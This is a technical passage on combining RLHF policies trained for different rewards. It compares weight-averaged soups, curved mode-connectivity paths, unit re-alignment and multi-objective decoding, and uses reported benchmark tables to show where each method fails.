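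A straight line still can't always match scalarised training. In the two-weight example, the best models for different values of μ lie on a curve, so even the best-placed line misses some of them. *Panacea* instead places the preference among the singular values of its LoRA update (the strengths of the update's main directions).

Wang and colleagues report that their models outperform and Pareto-dominate earlier methods. Their approach can cover different trade-offs with a single model. But training requires all the reward models at once and has to cover the whole range of weightings, so it is not a quick fix for two existing policies.

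A model can also score well on average over weightings but badly on some of them. For example, a model that scores 0.9 for most users but 0.3 for those who want an even balance still averages 0.84 if a tenth of the sampled weightings are near even. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the standard objective for such models maximises the expected reward over preferences, and proposes an adversarial distribution of preferences instead.

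### Bending the path

If the straight line has a barrier, there may still be a curve around it. Qin and colleagues fitted a quadratic Bézier curve between adapters that the straight line did not connect:

φ(t) = (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ_c + t²θ₂

The curve starts at θ₁ when t = 0 and ends at θ₂ when t = 1. The control point θ_c is a third set of weights that pulls the curve towards it. To fit θ_c, one repeatedly draws a random t, measures the loss at φ(t), and adjusts θ_c to lower that loss while keeping the endpoints fixed. The curve usually doesn't pass through θ_c, so θ_c can be a poor model itself. At t = 0.5, the model is half θ_c and a quarter of each endpoint.

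This works for two models of the same task because every point on the curve has the same goal. Two rewards give each point a different goal. If one fits the curve to the first reward alone, most of it may score well on that reward and badly on the second, with a sudden change near the second policy. Fitting it to the loss on ordinary text could keep the writing fluent but wouldn't control the trade-off at all. A more suitable objective is

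max over θ_c of E_t [ (1−t)R₁(φ(t)) + tR₂(φ(t)) ]

with a KL penalty. This is scalarised training at many weightings with fixed endpoints. It needs both reward models and a third training run, much like a waypoint. The difference is that a waypoint policy optimises one trade-off, while the control point has to serve all of them.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, looked for curved paths in two other kinds of model: DDPM, which generates images by removing noise in steps, and NanoCLIP, which matches images with text. For each kind, they trained two networks from different random seeds. Their path is a chain of networks instead of a formula. Starting from the first network, they repeat three steps:

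1. Move some of the layers a short way towards the second network.
2. Rescale each layer's weights to restore their original spread, because averaging separately trained weights shrinks it.
3. Train the network until its loss falls below a threshold, or until it reaches the maximum number of training rounds.

Moving all the layers at once failed, so the next attempt moved them in an order based on how data passes through the network. This reportedly produced a low-loss path for both kinds of model, although some layers did not quite reach the second network.

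For two rewards, the third step would have to raise the mixed reward for that part of the path. The method would then resemble ordinary scalarised training that starts each run from the previous run's policy. It might find good compromises, but each would need its own training, which would remove the main advantage of a soup.

A curve also needs testing on measures that were not used to fit it, because the loss on those can still peak along the curve, as it did for Juneja and colleagues' text classifiers.

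### Re-aligning the units

Re-alignment keeps the straight line but changes where it starts or ends, by replacing a model with an equivalent one that averages better.

Theus and colleagues first look for an order of one model's hidden units and attention heads, and a rotation of the vector passed between its layers, that bring its weights as close as possible to the other model's. They can then refine these choices by gradient descent on the loss of the interpolated models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), Li and Shen transform both models instead of one. After the first stage, they fix the order of heads and hidden units, because searching over orderings is inefficient in large models, and refine only continuous changes such as rotations. They report near-zero barriers on Wikipedia text for language models with 160 million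 weights, and small barriers for models with billions.

These models were trained separately, so their matching units were in different places. Two policies fine-tuned from one SFT model start with every unit matched, and a short RLHF run is unlikely to make two units swap roles. Re-alignment would then change almost nothing, and any barrier would have another cause. Checking this with the first stage takes fairly little compute, because it compares weights without training either policy. Randomly initialised LoRA adapters are an exception, because their columns have no shared order. Averaging the products BA solves that problem exactly, without a search.

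Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, deliberately created a mismatch. They trained one T5-large policy for relevance and another for factuality, and the soup initially did about as well as a method that mixes predictions. They then reversed the signs of two weight matrices, Q and K, in each of the last two layers of one policy. Attention depends on the product of these matrices, so the policy's answers did not change. But averaging a matrix with a near-copy of opposite sign gives almost zero, and the soup became noticeably worse. Re-alignment can undo such a reversal. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to cause one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real soups fail.

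### Mixing predictions

The method that Shi and colleagues propose is multi-objective decoding, or MOD. It keeps every policy and combines their probabilities for each next token s:

score(s) = π₁(s)^(1−μ) · π₂(s)^μ

At each step, MOD adds the token with the highest score to the answer, which is the same as picking the token with the highest average logit across the policies. A barrier between the policies' weights can't affect MOD, because it never averages the weights. The policies don't need the same architecture, as long as they split text into tokens in the same way.

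The rule is close to the ideal policy from the first section, but that policy mixes the log-probabilities of whole answers, and mixing token by token is not quite equivalent. Suppose both policies start with A or B equally often. After A, they give the same probabilities to the rest of the answer, but after B, each gives 99% to a different ending. Every answer that starts with B is then unlikely under at least one policy, so an even mix over whole answers starts with A 83% of the time. An even mix over single tokens starts with A only 50% of the time, because the endings don't affect the first token's probabilities. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance.

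They prove that weight averaging cannot always produce the ideal policy. Their example is a small network with three possible answers and three rewards, each of which gives 1 to a different answer. The reference policy chooses uniformly, and β is 1. Each trained policy uses its own hidden unit, with one weight into the unit and one out of it. Averaging scales both weights by λᵢ, so the averaged network gives answer i a logit of λᵢ².

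If the user gives the three rewards weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits must differ by 1/3 from one answer to the next. That requires the λᵢ to add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) = 1.39, but they must add up to 1, so no soup is exactly ideal. But the shortfall is small here. Setting λ to the user's weights gives the answers probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, against the ideal 23%, 32% and 45%. The proof rules out a general guarantee that some soup will be ideal, but it doesn't establish a loss barrier or a large shortfall.

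Shi and colleagues' measurements are more informative. They trained three Llama-2 7B policies with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and published the scores of each policy and many mixtures. From these scores one can work out the chord for three policies, which is the average from choosing one at random for each prompt. With equal weights:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
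|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of policy | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The soup falls below the chord on harmlessness and humour, so it fails the connectivity condition for policies trained on different reward models. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error over the 2,000 test prompts is about 0.03, and the humour shortfall of 0.14 is too large to be due to chance. But the soup gains on helpfulness, and choosing randomly among the policies, in any proportions, cannot match it on all three rewards, so the problem is mostly calibration. MOD also falls below the chord, on helpfulness.

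Shi and colleagues describe the difference between 0.44 and 0.39 as a 12.8% improvement, but that percentage depends on where each reward's zero is. Adding 1 to every score would reduce it to 3.6%. MOD had the higher weighted score in seven of the ten mixed weightings they tested, and the soup in the other three. Xie and colleagues' comparison also suggests a small difference. For helpfulness and harmlessness, MOD's hypervolume was 1.08 and the soup's was 1.06. For helpfulness and humour, MOD's was 1.09 and the soup's was 1.12.

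A more serious failure occurred in an experiment by Shi and colleagues, who trained three copies of Mistral-7B with DPO for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, then scored equal mixtures on 200 prompts.

| | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for helpfulness | 66.7 | 40.8 | 44.4 |
| Policy for complexity | 65.5 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| Policy for verbosity | 63.1 | 40.5 | 44.9 |
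| Rewarded soup | 65.9 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| MOD | 67.3 | 41.3 | 45.6 |

The soup scored below all three policies on complexity and verbosity, which slider calibration can't explain. It also did so in three more versions of the experiment, which replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the SFT model. In one of those, the soup was below all three on helpfulness too, at 58.4 against 61.9 for the lowest policy.

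The soup's low verbosity might still not reflect a barrier. Averaging three perpendicular updates of equal length gives an update only 58% as long as each of them. If the policies became wordier only after moving some distance from the SFT model, the soup may not have moved far enough. Multiplying its update by 1.7 would restore the original length and test this explanation. If the soup's verbosity stayed low at that distance, a barrier would be more likely. The SFT model's own scores would also help.

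Scaling an update is safer than subtracting one policy from another. Shi and colleagues combined two DPO policies with weights of 3 and −2. The resulting soup repeated one word, while MOD still wrote coherent text. Yet Bone Soup uses the same weights when β = 0.6 and a user cares about only one reward. Its policies train on similar mixes of rewards, which may keep them close enough for these weights to work.

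MOD can fail too. Shi and colleagues used it to combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, which weight averaging can't do because the models differ in size. When the three models had nearly equal shares in the mix, the combination solved 22.0% of coding problems, less than any of them alone (26.2%, 27.4% and 41.7%). When the coding model had a 75% share, the combination solved 45.1%.

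The main drawback of MOD is that combining three policies requires running three models for each token and keeping all of them in memory. Storing one base model with three LoRA adapters saves most of the memory but little of the computation. A soup needs no more computation or memory to run than a single policy, however many policites went into it.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which failure the measurements show, so it is worth plotting each reward against λ before paying for new training.

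| What the measurements show | What to try | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Good trade-offs at unexpected values of λ | Recalibrate λ | Scoring more mixtures |
| Above the chord, but worse than scalarised training | A waypoint or Bone Soup | At least one more run for a waypoint; about 3.2 for Bone Soup, which can't reuse the original policies |
| A dip that disappears when the update is longer | Spherical mixing or a longer update | Almost none |
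| A dip between models with different starting weights | Average the LoRA products, or re-align full models | None for the products; a search for full models |
| A dip that remains between policies with a shared start | MOD, or training the mixtures themselves | Running every policy, or a new training run |

A curved path could also avoid the last kind of dip, but fitting a curve to two rewards takes about as much work as training the mixtures, and there is less evidence that curved paths work for language models.

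None of these remedies reliably prevents the abrupt changes in behaviour described in the previous section. MOD can still switch suddenly from one token to another, because it always picks the one with the highest score. Training the mixtures doesn't prevent them either if the objective is only average reward.
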